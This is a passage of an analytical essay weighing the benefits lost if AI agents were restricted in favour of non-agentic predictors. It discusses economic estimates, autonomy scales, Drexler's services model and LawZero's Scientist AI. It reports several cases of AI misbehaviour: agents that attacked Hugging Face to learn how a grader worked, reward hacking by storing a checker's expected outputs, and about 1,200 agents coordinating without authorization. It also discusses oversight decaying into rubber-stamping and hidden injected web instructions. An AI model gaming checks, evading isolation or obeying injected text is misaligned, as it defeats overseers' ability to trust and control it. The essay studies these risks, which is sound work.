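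Critics have raised three main objections to the essay. One is that the statistics may underestimate the value of R&D because firms that did not pay for a discovery also benefit from it. Erdil and Barnett accept that this is possible, but reply that too many other factors affect TFP across places and periods for R&D to explain most of the variation. In some influential models, R&D causes all TFP growth, and even these imply an elasticity of only about 0.3. Doubling R&D would then raise output by 23%, less than half the gain from doubling labour.

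Another objection is that GDP would miss much of the value of a cure for cancer. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett distinguish R&D from technological progress as a whole. Medical progress also depends on people and infrastructure outside research to make the instruments, build the laboratories and deliver the treatments, so they predict that broad automation will be the main source of medical progress too. They may be right, but their figures do not establish this, because the 20% share and the elasticity of 0.6 both measure market output. They offer no comparable estimate for years of healthy life.

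The third objection is that AI that automated AI research could produce better AI, which would do the research faster still, and research would then matter far more than it has in the past. Erdil and Barnett think this feedback loop would be about as likely as not to sustain itself if research needed only researchers. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and better ideas can only partly make up for a shortage of it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If two inputs have equal weight and σ is below 1, increasing one without limit while the other stays fixed multiplies output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would cap output at about five times its starting level, a large gain but far from explosive growth.

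But the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. At 0.9 it is 512 times, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research. They also point out that earlier automation of programming had not greatly accelerated science, but critics replied that AI coding tools had only just become good. The tools have improved a great deal since, so this part of the reply is now weak. Even strong feedback would not support the case for AI without agents, because AI research consists largely of long sequences of short steps on a computer, where waiting for human approval slows work the most.

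The economists Jones and Tonetti describe something like Amdahl's law for the whole economy, in which the tasks that improve slowly limit overall growth. They find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the main benefit of automating a task is that it then improves at the pace of machines. At a 3-point difference, an automated task becomes about twice as productive after 24 years as one that started at the same level and stayed with people. The output lost to a restriction that kept many tasks with people would therefore grow every year.

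Jones and Tonetti also give a reason to expect less from agents. The tasks that people still do act as "weak links" that hold back total output, even after machines take over most of the others. In a January 2026 version of their paper, they calculated that accelerating automation would make output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. Agents that worked only on computers would leave many of these weak links in place, including most physical work.

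### The virtual biologist

The argument from growth has the least bearing on medicine, where supporters of non-agentic AI are most confident. Dario Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that delegation matters there too. Biologists often complain that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that people should think of AI as a "virtual biologist" that performs all the tasks biologists do, including designing and running experiments and inventing new methods of measurement. He says people most often misunderstand him as describing a tool for analysing data.

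Amodei expects such AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks these discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system it relies on, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that even very capable AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

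He also concedes that people can do the physical work, as they did for Robin. The virtual biologist could control laboratory robots, or it could work by "simply telling humans which experiments to run", as a senior scientist tells graduate students. The CRISPR example may be a larger concession, because what biologists lacked for 25 years was an idea, and a predictor that connected published findings might have supplied it.

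But besides naming the next experiment, a senior scientist decides which questions are worth pursuing, remembers what has failed and abandons projects that aren't making progress. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes this kind of work, since the system autonomously completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. Bengio's Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much they would reveal, but people would have to do the rest of the senior scientist's job. So although Amodei concedes a lot about who carries out the research, he still largely expects AI to direct it.

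The allowance also becomes less practical as the number of experiments grows. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If just one copy designed an experiment every ten minutes, and each experiment took a technician a day to carry out, the laboratory would need 144 technicians to keep up. Robots can help. According to Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), AI-directed robots at one laboratory ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or roughly 165 a day. The scientists stress that people must still provide the right questions and constraints. One of them used to rush her designs to leave time for the manual work. She now designs more carefully and lets the robot run the experiments overnight.

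Overnight work of this kind can be done without an agent. A scientist could approve a hundred experiments in the evening, and ordinary software could run them before morning. Requiring human approval, but allowing it for whole batches, would therefore preserve much of the gain. The system could not, however, look at the first ten results at midnight and change the other ninety experiments without asking anyone.

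Laboratories also use agents for more mundane work. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), both institutes use them to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate work, tasks that can stretch a research project into years. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner*, Kexin Huang, who helped create the biomedical agent Biomni, says it is needed because there is more biomedical data than researchers can analyse. So even data analysis, which Amodei contrasts with his virtual biologist, includes much work that scientists would like to delegate.

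### Searching, negotiating and contracting

Economists also have reason to expect large gains from delegation because it could lower transaction costs. These are the costs, on top of the price, of finding a seller, agreeing terms, writing a contract and making sure the seller keeps to it. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that they help explain why firms exist. A company employs its own staff partly because hiring an outsider for each job would take too much searching and haggling. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do this work at very low cost, which would change what firms do themselves and what they buy.

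They expect agents to do some of the work that people now do themselves or pay an intermediary to do. They think it may matter even more that agents would make some deals worthwhile that nobody would otherwise attempt. An agent can compare thousands of options, negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going for months, because it uses computing power instead of a person's time. For example, it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

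*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the example of hiring a caterer. The customer's agent asks a caterer's agent about dates and dietary needs, which would otherwise take a phone call. Some invented numbers show what this could be worth. Suppose caterers charge between $800 and $1,200 for the same meal, with every price in that range equally likely. The lowest of *n* quotes then averages 800 + 400/(*n* + 1) dollars. If a call takes half an hour, which the customer values at $10, the customer should stop after five calls, since a sixth would lower the expected price by only $9.50. The customer pays $867 on average and spends $50 worth of time. An agent that can make an enquiry for 10 cents should contact 62 caterers. The average price falls to $806 and the enquiries cost about $6, so the customer is $104 better off than by phoning.

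Only part of this is a gain to society. About $60 comes from the lower price, and unless the cheaper caterer also has lower costs, that money just moves from caterers to the customer. The other $44 is effort the customer saves. But 62 caterers now have to answer an enquiry for a single job. If each spends five minutes on it, at $20 an hour, they lose about $103 worth of time in total, compared with $8 before. The extra $95 is more than the $44 saved, so the agent has made society worse off. The problem disappears if the caterers have agents that answer for 10 cents a reply.

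Shahidi and colleagues warn of this kind of congestion in hiring, where AI makes it so easy to apply for a job that employers have trouble finding the right candidate. They add that sellers may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare, and they leave open whether people will be better off overall. Agents also don't solve the problem by dealing with each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early studies in which shopping agents made systematically biased choices and negotiations between agents gave lopsided results. It also notes that current technical standards let agents identify themselves and pay, but do not determine who gets something that many agents want.

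Some of the savings would survive a ban on agents. Shahidi and colleagues count advice as a way to lower transaction costs, and cite evidence that AI help with writing job applications makes applicants considerably more likely to be hired. They also expect AI to help people work out and state their preferences, so that markets could use matching methods that require each participant to rank thousands of options. A system can help someone rank jobs or houses without being able to sign a contract. But it could not make 62 enquiries unless the ban allowed it to contact sellers.

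Anthropic tested full delegation with real goods in December 2025 (*Project Deal*, 2026). An AI model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them with budgets of $100 each, without anyone approving the deals. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from an AI company spending money it had given them, so other people might be less enthusiastic. In parallel trials, agents running on a weaker model got worse prices, and the people they represented didn't seem to notice.

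Anthropic did not compare this with a version in which people approved each deal, but if the buyer and seller had each spent 30 seconds on every deal, the total would have been about three hours, or less than three minutes per person. Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests that some people would have turned down good deals. They might also have caught some bad ones, such as when one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

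## The case for limited autonomy

Supporters of limited autonomy would keep most agents and exclude only the most autonomous, whereas defenders of predictors and defenders of agents often argue as if society had to choose between the two. In the supporters' view, a restriction would still allow software that handles a firm's invoices and cars that drive themselves, so society would forgo only the benefits that require an unbounded system. They disagree about where the limit should lie.

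### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, thinks the danger comes from a combination of properties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he grades AI systems on three of them:

- A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily modify it to do so.
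- It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

Driverless cars are strong in autonomy and AlphaFold in intelligence, but neither is strong in generality. GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, is strong only in generality. Aguirre would let developers build all of these, and his requirements tighten as the properties accumulate:

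| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guarantee that the risk is bounded, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

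Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had taken care. They could avoid it by showing that their system lacked one of these properties. A driverless car would qualify because it is narrow, a personal assistant because its abilities are limited, and a question-answering system because it is passive. This allows much more than a rule requiring human approval of each action, which would take cars such as Waymo's off the road because no passenger could approve every turn of the wheel.

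Autonomous systems would still need guaranteed limits on what they can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number. Other safety-critical industries already publish such figures, including the expected time between failures. The best reason to believe the number would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025 such proofs worked only for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre expected AI to extend them.

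Aguirre believes that society "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of the full combination. Some of the most capable systems are narrow, and he argues that physicists and biologists need powerful tools more than they need artificial colleagues. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he does not estimate it. His plan would also cap the computing power used for any model, at a level above anything developers had used when he wrote. The cap would limit predictors as well as agents, so not all of the benefits lost under his plan would be lost because of restrictions on autonomy.

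The three properties are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Aguirre concedes that developers who greatly increase one tend to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Even driving, nominally a narrow task, requires broad knowledge of the world to do reliably. The examples are also dated, because in early 2025 autonomy was the property that general models most clearly lacked. The leading models now complete long software tasks by themselves, so Aguirre's strictest category could include products that firms already use, and the restriction would mean giving up more than it would have then.

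### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues look only at autonomy. Their scale sorts systems by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls:

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | The whole program |
| Router | When each part of the program runs | How each part works |
| Tool call | How functions run, such as the inputs they receive | Which functions run |
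| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, because the model writes and runs new code | Nothing |

The researchers then go through 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness, and ask how more autonomy would affect each. Sometimes it brings both benefits and risks. More autonomy can make an accurate agent more efficient, for example, but people can lose the time they saved if they have to trace a chain of errors. The researchers find that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Security also helps explain why they draw the line below the fifth level. Developers control what code a system can use at the first four levels, so they can block actions such as sending messages to outsiders, but a fifth-level system writes its own code and could open a route that no developer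 foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", but their analysis doesn't establish this. They gathered claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and did not measure how much benefit any level of autonomy provides. They even write, in their entry on assistance, that each higher level offers users more help.

How much benefit their proposal would sacrifice also depends on its wording. Their table puts any model that writes and runs new code at the top level, while their text reserves that level for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". The table's definition would forbid ordinary coding agents and any research system that writes its own analysis programs, whereas the text's definition would allow both if the code ran in a closed environment with fixed permissions. Since software is among the main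 uses of agents, the choice between these definitions could matter more than everything else the rule affects.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people would hardly miss the systems that such rules exclude. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task. His argument has four steps:

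1. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem.
2. No single service of this kind needs every ability.
3. Demand changes, so people also need a way to create new services. That work consists of understanding a request and then designing, testing and upgrading a system, which AI can provide as a further set of services.
4. A collection that includes these development services can come to do anything a general agent could do, so the agent adds no compelling value.

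In Drexler's model, generality belongs to the whole collection of services rather than to any single one. Even a translation service would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Some services would be agents with bounded tasks, so the model still involves plenty of delegation.

Drexler illustrates the case for limited autonomy with engineering design. One AI component discusses with the client what to build, a second turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates possible designs, simulates them and scores them. People then choose among the designs. Drexler describes human oversight here as a source of value, because finding out what the client wants is part of the job no matter how capable the designer is.

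The fourth step is partly true by definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean "general", so anyone who thinks an agent could offer something extra must doubt that the collection is feasible or coherent. The practical question is whether many bounded systems work together as well as one system that handles the whole problem. In a follow-up four years later, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the new language models quite well, although the technology had developed very differently from what he expected. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that systems with many components have become dominant.

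More recent evidence is less favourable. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites one researcher's estimate that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI, with the rest due to single agents that can work for a long time. It also reports that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. This counts against dividing work into many small pieces, but less strongly against bounded tasks, since a single agent that spends a week on one mathematical problem still has a bounded task.

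The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different reason to think that limits on agents would leave most of AI's intelligence intact. In his account, a large language model gets most of its capability from training on a fixed body of text, and a light layer of further training and instructions turns it into a chatbot or a trading agent. He estimated that the first stage used 99.9% of the computing power for models of GPT-4's generation. He argued that learning mainly by acting would be far too slow because the model would have to wait for the result of each action.

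Barak argues that the same large model can serve as either a tool or an agent, so a rule about the light layer need not make the model less knowledgeable. He does not claim that tools could deliver the same economic benefits as agents, and he expects AI to drive, write code and trade. The 99.9% figure is now a poor guide, since developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Others can also easily add a light layer, for example with a scaffold.

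### A month of bookkeeping

How much a limit costs depends on how often a person has to step in. Consider a small firm with 600 transactions a month. A bookkeeper who spends three minutes on each needs 30 hours. Suppose an AI system can do the same work in five actions per transaction, such as opening a receipt, choosing an account and matching the entry to the bank statement. That makes 3,000 actions a month. The firm could supervise them in three ways:

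- A person approves every action. At 20 seconds each, this takes 16 hours and 40 minutes.
- The system drafts the entries and stops once a week. A person spends 15 minutes on each of four weekly summaries, and two minutes on each of the 30 transactions that the system has marked as uncertain. This takes two hours.
- The system finishes the month without approval, which takes no human time.

If the system made no mistakes, approving every action would keep 44% of the labour savings from full delegation, and weekly checkpoints would keep 93%. Moving to weekly checkpoints would therefore recover most of the savings lost by approving every action.

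The time spent correcting mistakes can reverse the order. Suppose the system gets six entries (1%) wrong. Each takes five minutes to correct if someone notices it promptly, but an hour if it surfaces at tax time, when other figures depend on it. A person who carefully approves every action catches all six, one who reviews the work only at the checkpoints catches four, and with full delegation nobody catches any.

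| Rule | Approval | Correcting errors | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 16 h 40 min | 30 min | 17 h 10 min |
| Weekly checkpoints | 2 h | 2 h 20 min | 4 h 20 min |
| No approval | 0 | 6 h | 6 h |

Working with checkpoints now takes the least time. Full delegation would take slightly less if the system made only three mistakes a month, but even with a perfect system the checkpoints would take only two hours. Nobody needs the books finished in minutes, so the limit that Amdahl's law places on the speed of supervised work matters little here.

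Supervision can also take less time as more firms use the same service. Drexler points out that AI systems can pool their experience, so a question one person has answered doesn't have to come up again elsewhere. If half of the 30 uncertain transactions were of a kind another firm had already resolved, the checkpoints would take an hour and a half instead of two hours.

Bookkeeping suits checkpoints unusually well because people can reverse most entries, and an error in one rarely affects the next. In many other tasks, each step depends on the last. Aguirre notes that a task of 20 steps, each 97% reliable, succeeds only about half the time (0.97²⁰ = 0.54). If each step were 99.9% reliable, an agent could take about 690 steps before its chance of success fell to one half. The sensible number of steps between checkpoints therefore grows as systems improve, and a law that fixed it at 20 would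 prevent more benefit each year.

### Whether the limits would hold

Bounded systems might together behave like the agent the rule excludes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI" and gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. With enough agents of different kinds, a network might be able to do almost any task, and people might not notice when it reached that point.

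*From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that such groups, including fully automated companies, could have goals that differ from those of their members. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated without authorization during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

Drexler anticipated the problem in 2019 and said it needed further study. He expected developers to learn which arrangements of services cause trouble, and thought this would be easier than controlling a single agent that could rewrite itself. Tomašev and colleagues want rules for the group of agents as well as for each agent. The agents would trade services in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the financial system, and a person would check outputs before they affected anything outside that market.

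These checks bring back some of the human work that limited autonomy was meant to avoid. A financial report needs only one check, when it leaves the market. An agent that contacts 62 caterers would need 62 checks, unless a single approval could cover the whole batch. Limiting each agent separately may preserve nearly all of the benefit but restrict very little, while limits on the whole group are more effective but give up more of the benefit.

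Approval can also become a formality. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is usually right. Someone who has approved 2,000 correct bookkeeping actions may stop reading new ones. If each approval then took two seconds and caught nothing, the firm would spend an hour and 40 minutes on approvals and another six hours on late corrections. That total of seven hours and 40 minutes is more than it would spend with no approval at all.

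One remedy is to ask people for fewer, more meaningful decisions, as the weekly checkpoints do. Drexler would also use other AI systems to criticize proposals and monitor results, so that people could focus on the doubtful cases. Another remedy is a limit that holds even when nobody is paying attention. If the bank refuses any payment above $500 that the owner has not signed, the bookkeeping system cannot make one, even if the owner has become careless about everything else. Such a limit is close to what Aguirre means by a guarantee. It takes almost no human time, but it works only for harms that someone can define in advance.

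Competition could also loosen the limits on autonomy. Even if everyone obeyed the rule, each firm would have reason to use all the autonomy it allowed and to lobby for more. Drexler accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in missile defence and financial trading. He expects less pressure for it in strategy, where decisions take longer and mistakes do more damage. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list. People can also approve a plan in advance that includes fast responses to particular events, as governments do with nuclear strategy.

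Much ordinary business falls between these cases. A company that sets prices, orders stock and schedules staff makes thousands of decisions a day, each too small to interest a director, but together they largely determine what the company does. Drexler's distinction does not settle how many of these decisions a person should approve. Aguirre proposes strict liability, so that a developer who gave a general and highly capable system more autonomy would have to pay for the harm it caused. That would deter some firms, but others would accept the liability if they expected to earn more from the extra autonomy than they would pay in damages.

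## Whether a highly capable predictor can be built without agency

Replacing agents with predictors preserves most of the benefit only if the predictors are about as capable as the agents. If AI systems need goals and actions to become intelligent, a ban on training them to pursue goals would leave people with worse advice as well as less help. LawZero holds that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. Gwern expects the best system that cannot act to be less intelligent than the best agent, possibly by a wide margin.

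### Learning by choosing what to test

Gwern argues that some data are far more informative than others, so a learner that chooses its data does better than one that takes whatever it gets. Records of expert behaviour omit situations that experts never get into. For example, programs that learned the board game Go only from human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the records had tried them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in its human games.

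Gwern also argues that agents can match tools at anything. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it does as well as a tool where actions are useless and better where they help. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Gwern accepts that someone could grant this argument and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent. The main reason for wanting a predictor is that an agent restricted to answering questions might still choose its answers for their effects, and the argument does not address this. It also does not show that the model itself needs goals. A predictor connected to a scaffold can search the web or run code, so this system can do at least as much as the predictor alone.

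A search for a threshold shows the value of choosing which data to collect. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. It knows that the highest dose works, and that every dose above the lowest effective one works too. It first tries dose 512. If the drug works, the answer is between 1 and 512; otherwise it is between 513 and 1,024. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

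A laboratory that has to fix all its tests beforehand needs 1,023, one for each pair of neighbouring doses. For example, only a test of dose 300 can show whether the lowest effective dose is 300 or 301. If the number of doses doubled to 2,048, this laboratory would need 1,024 more tests, while one that chooses each test after seeing the last result would need one more. Gwern cites the general result that, for some problems, choosing each example in light of the last reduces the number needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

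But a predictor can provide this advantage without running any tests itself. Before the first test, it should give dose 512 a 50% chance of working, so that dose is the most informative one to test. A person runs the test and enters the result, and the predictor's updated probabilities show which dose to test next. The laboratory still needs only ten tests and learns as much as it would with an agent, although the work has to be handed over between the system and a person ten times.

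It can also reduce the number of handovers by testing several evenly spaced doses at once:

| Rounds of testing | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Two rounds eliminate 94% of the tests. The remaining handovers, like other human steps, matter least where the tests are slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution as soon as another program has generated it. In mathematics, a scaffold instead of a person could pass on the results.

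Some of the choices on Gwern's list are too small and frequent for people to make, such as which examples a network should train on at each step and how long it should compute. Many of these choices do not require a goal in the outside world. Attention, for example, lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, and language models learn it just by predicting text. In their 2026 paper on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component choose searches and other tool calls, provided that its training defines success as better predictions rather than as some effect on the world.

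More recent evidence weakly favours Gwern. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had discovered for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. That benchmark mainly tests how well a model acts, so the result does not show that exploration also improves prediction.

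### How current models learned to reason

Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem for predictors, because current models owe much of their reasoning ability to it. Bengio describes how developers first train a model to imitate human text, and then train it by trial and error in three ways:

- Reasoning training rewards correct answers to problems whose answers a computer or person can check. The model learns to write out a private "chain of thought" before it answers.
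- Agentic training rewards the model for completing tasks in the outside world, for instance by using software or dealing with people.
- Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

Bengio explains that researchers call the resulting systems goal-seeking because training teaches them to work out the effects of their actions and choose the actions that achieve certain goals. Agentic training clearly fits this description, and so does alignment training, since the reward depends on how someone reacts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of what it writes.

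It is less clear that reasoning training alone creates agency. Suppose a model must count the prime numbers below 1,000. The answer is 168 whatever the model writes, so the model cannot earn the reward by changing the world. In this respect, the reward resembles a score for accurate prediction.

On the other hand, the model learns to choose each reasoning step for what it will lead to. This is a kind of planning, even if it concerns only the model's own text, and the skill might carry over once someone gives the model tools. A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without solving the problem. For example, if the checker runs a program on ten test cases, a program that stores the ten expected outputs earns the full reward.

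Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a recent incident in which AI agents went to great lengths to learn how their work would be checked. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking challenges, each of which required them to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. The agents found a way to calculate the codes without breaking in. They expected the automated grader to inspect their activity records and reject this shortcut, so they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader actually checked only the codes. Because the agents had tools, and leading models usually go through all three kinds of training, it is unclear whether reasoning training alone would have led to the same behaviour.

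A cleaner test would take several copies of one model, give one reinforcement learning only on reasoning and another no reinforcement learning, and compare what each does with the same tools. Even the copy without reinforcement learning might pursue goals. Bengio notes that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals, and that the model picks these up by imitation. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

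If reasoning training turned out to be harmless, a ban on training models towards goals could exempt it, and non-agentic systems would keep much of the reasoning ability of current models. Otherwise, developers would need another way to teach models to reason.

### LawZero's alternative

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a design that avoids both imitating people and rewarding a model for its effects. The design requires separating what is true from what people have written, so software would first mark every record in the data as either a fact or a claim. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts, and nearly everything else counts as a claim that a certain source made at a certain time.

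This marking is meant to keep human goals out of the predictor. A model that learns to continue a manipulative letter learns to write manipulatively. Learning to explain the letter would instead teach it that the author wanted something. Similarly, if a web page contained hidden text telling AI systems to ignore their instructions, the predictor would treat that text as a fact about the page rather than as an order to follow.

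The predictor is then trained to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a prior. In the 2025 proposal, the prior favours short explanations. For a question *y* in context *x*, with a fixed dataset *D*, the target is *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *P*₀ is the prior. The predictor gets a perfect training score only if it gives this probability for every question. The target can still be wrong if the data are poor.

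Calculating the target exactly would take far too much computing power. A neural network therefore makes a quick estimate, and a component called the Explainer can improve it by proposing intermediate statements, much as a chain of thought does in current models. Suppose the network first estimates that a drug has a 50% chance of lowering blood pressure. The Explainer then proposes that the drug might block a certain enzyme. The predictor gives this a probability of 70%, and estimates that the drug has a 90% chance of lowering blood pressure if it blocks the enzyme and a 20% chance if it does not. Together, these imply that the drug has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% chance of lowering blood pressure. This is inconsistent with the first estimate of 50%, and training adjusts the network to reduce such inconsistencies. The system could thus learn to reason without a reward for reaching an outcome.

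LawZero's rule that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers would forbid more than ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer also couldn't try out versions of a predictor on users and keep those that increase usage. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps has become a "secret agent", because Google presumably tests changes in this way. Over many rounds, such testing could select for software that steers people, although nobody gave it a goal.

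The rule also limits how the predictor can learn from its own experiments. A laboratory can include the latest results in its next question, as in the search for a dose, but the network learns from them only if developers add them to the data for a later training run. Under this rule, AlphaGo would improve more slowly, through separate training runs instead of continuously through play.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the rule should achieve with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the published prediction, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so any prediction in that range is self-fulfilling. A system with the goal of bringing the number to 5 would predict 75% when the number was below 5 and 25% when it was above. Their proposed formal condition requires a predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it predicts 75% at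 3, it must predict 25% at −3, and at zero it must predict 50%. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the condition does not exclude every goal.

If a task requires agency, a scaffold supplies it. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and a guardrail compares the risks with limits that people have set. Suppose the chance of an outage is 0.1% without the patch and 0.3% with it. A guardrail that allows the risk to double at most would block the patch.

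### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it multiplies the odds of some specified harm by more than a set factor, compared with never releasing an answer. They sort all possible predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the target. Before training, dangerous predictors make up at most a share *R* of any group. Training can raise that share by at most a factor *C*. At any point in training,

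probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the result depends almost entirely on how large *C* and *R* are, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful effects, although it could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

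They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the intuition behind the number does depend on independence. A single fault, such as a consistent misunderstanding of what counts as harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 10,000 had that fault, *R* would be about 10⁻⁴. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that *R* is too large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

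The safety case also assumes that the target is safe when people use it behind the guardrail for a long time. This assumption could fail, because the acceptable risks of individual answers could add up to an unacceptable one. The safety case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting, or agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls it a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Bengio and colleagues specify what marking facts and claims should achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it, and the algorithm would have to work on most of the text that a large model learns from.

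The theorem concerns danger, not capability, which is the more important limitation for estimating the forgone benefit. The paper separately argues that the predictor's answers approach the target with enough data and computing power, but it doesn't estimate how much is enough. LawZero says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of the training objective, the predictor might need ten times as much computing power as an ordinary model to become equally accurate.

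Bengio and colleagues think the predictor could match a language model's knowledge because someone could ask it how likely each possible next word is in a given text, and its answers would reproduce what a language model does. A predictor that answered all such questions well would therefore know at least as much. This argument shows that the design can represent the knowledge, but not that training would produce it at a reasonable cost. The design also calls for training the predictor from scratch, although the researchers suggest adapting an existing language model as an experiment.

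### Progress by late 2026

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

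A guardrail would be useful, but it would not settle whether predictors can replace agents, because recognizing when another system's action is too risky may be much easier than finding a new drug. A guardrail for existing models would also make agents safer to use, so its success might strengthen the case for allowing them. A predictor that matched the leading models on difficult scientific questions at a similar cost would be better evidence. The critics Wiblin mentioned thought that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter. LawZero's schedule gives that concern some support, because the models Scientist AI has to match keep improving.

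### From predictor to agent

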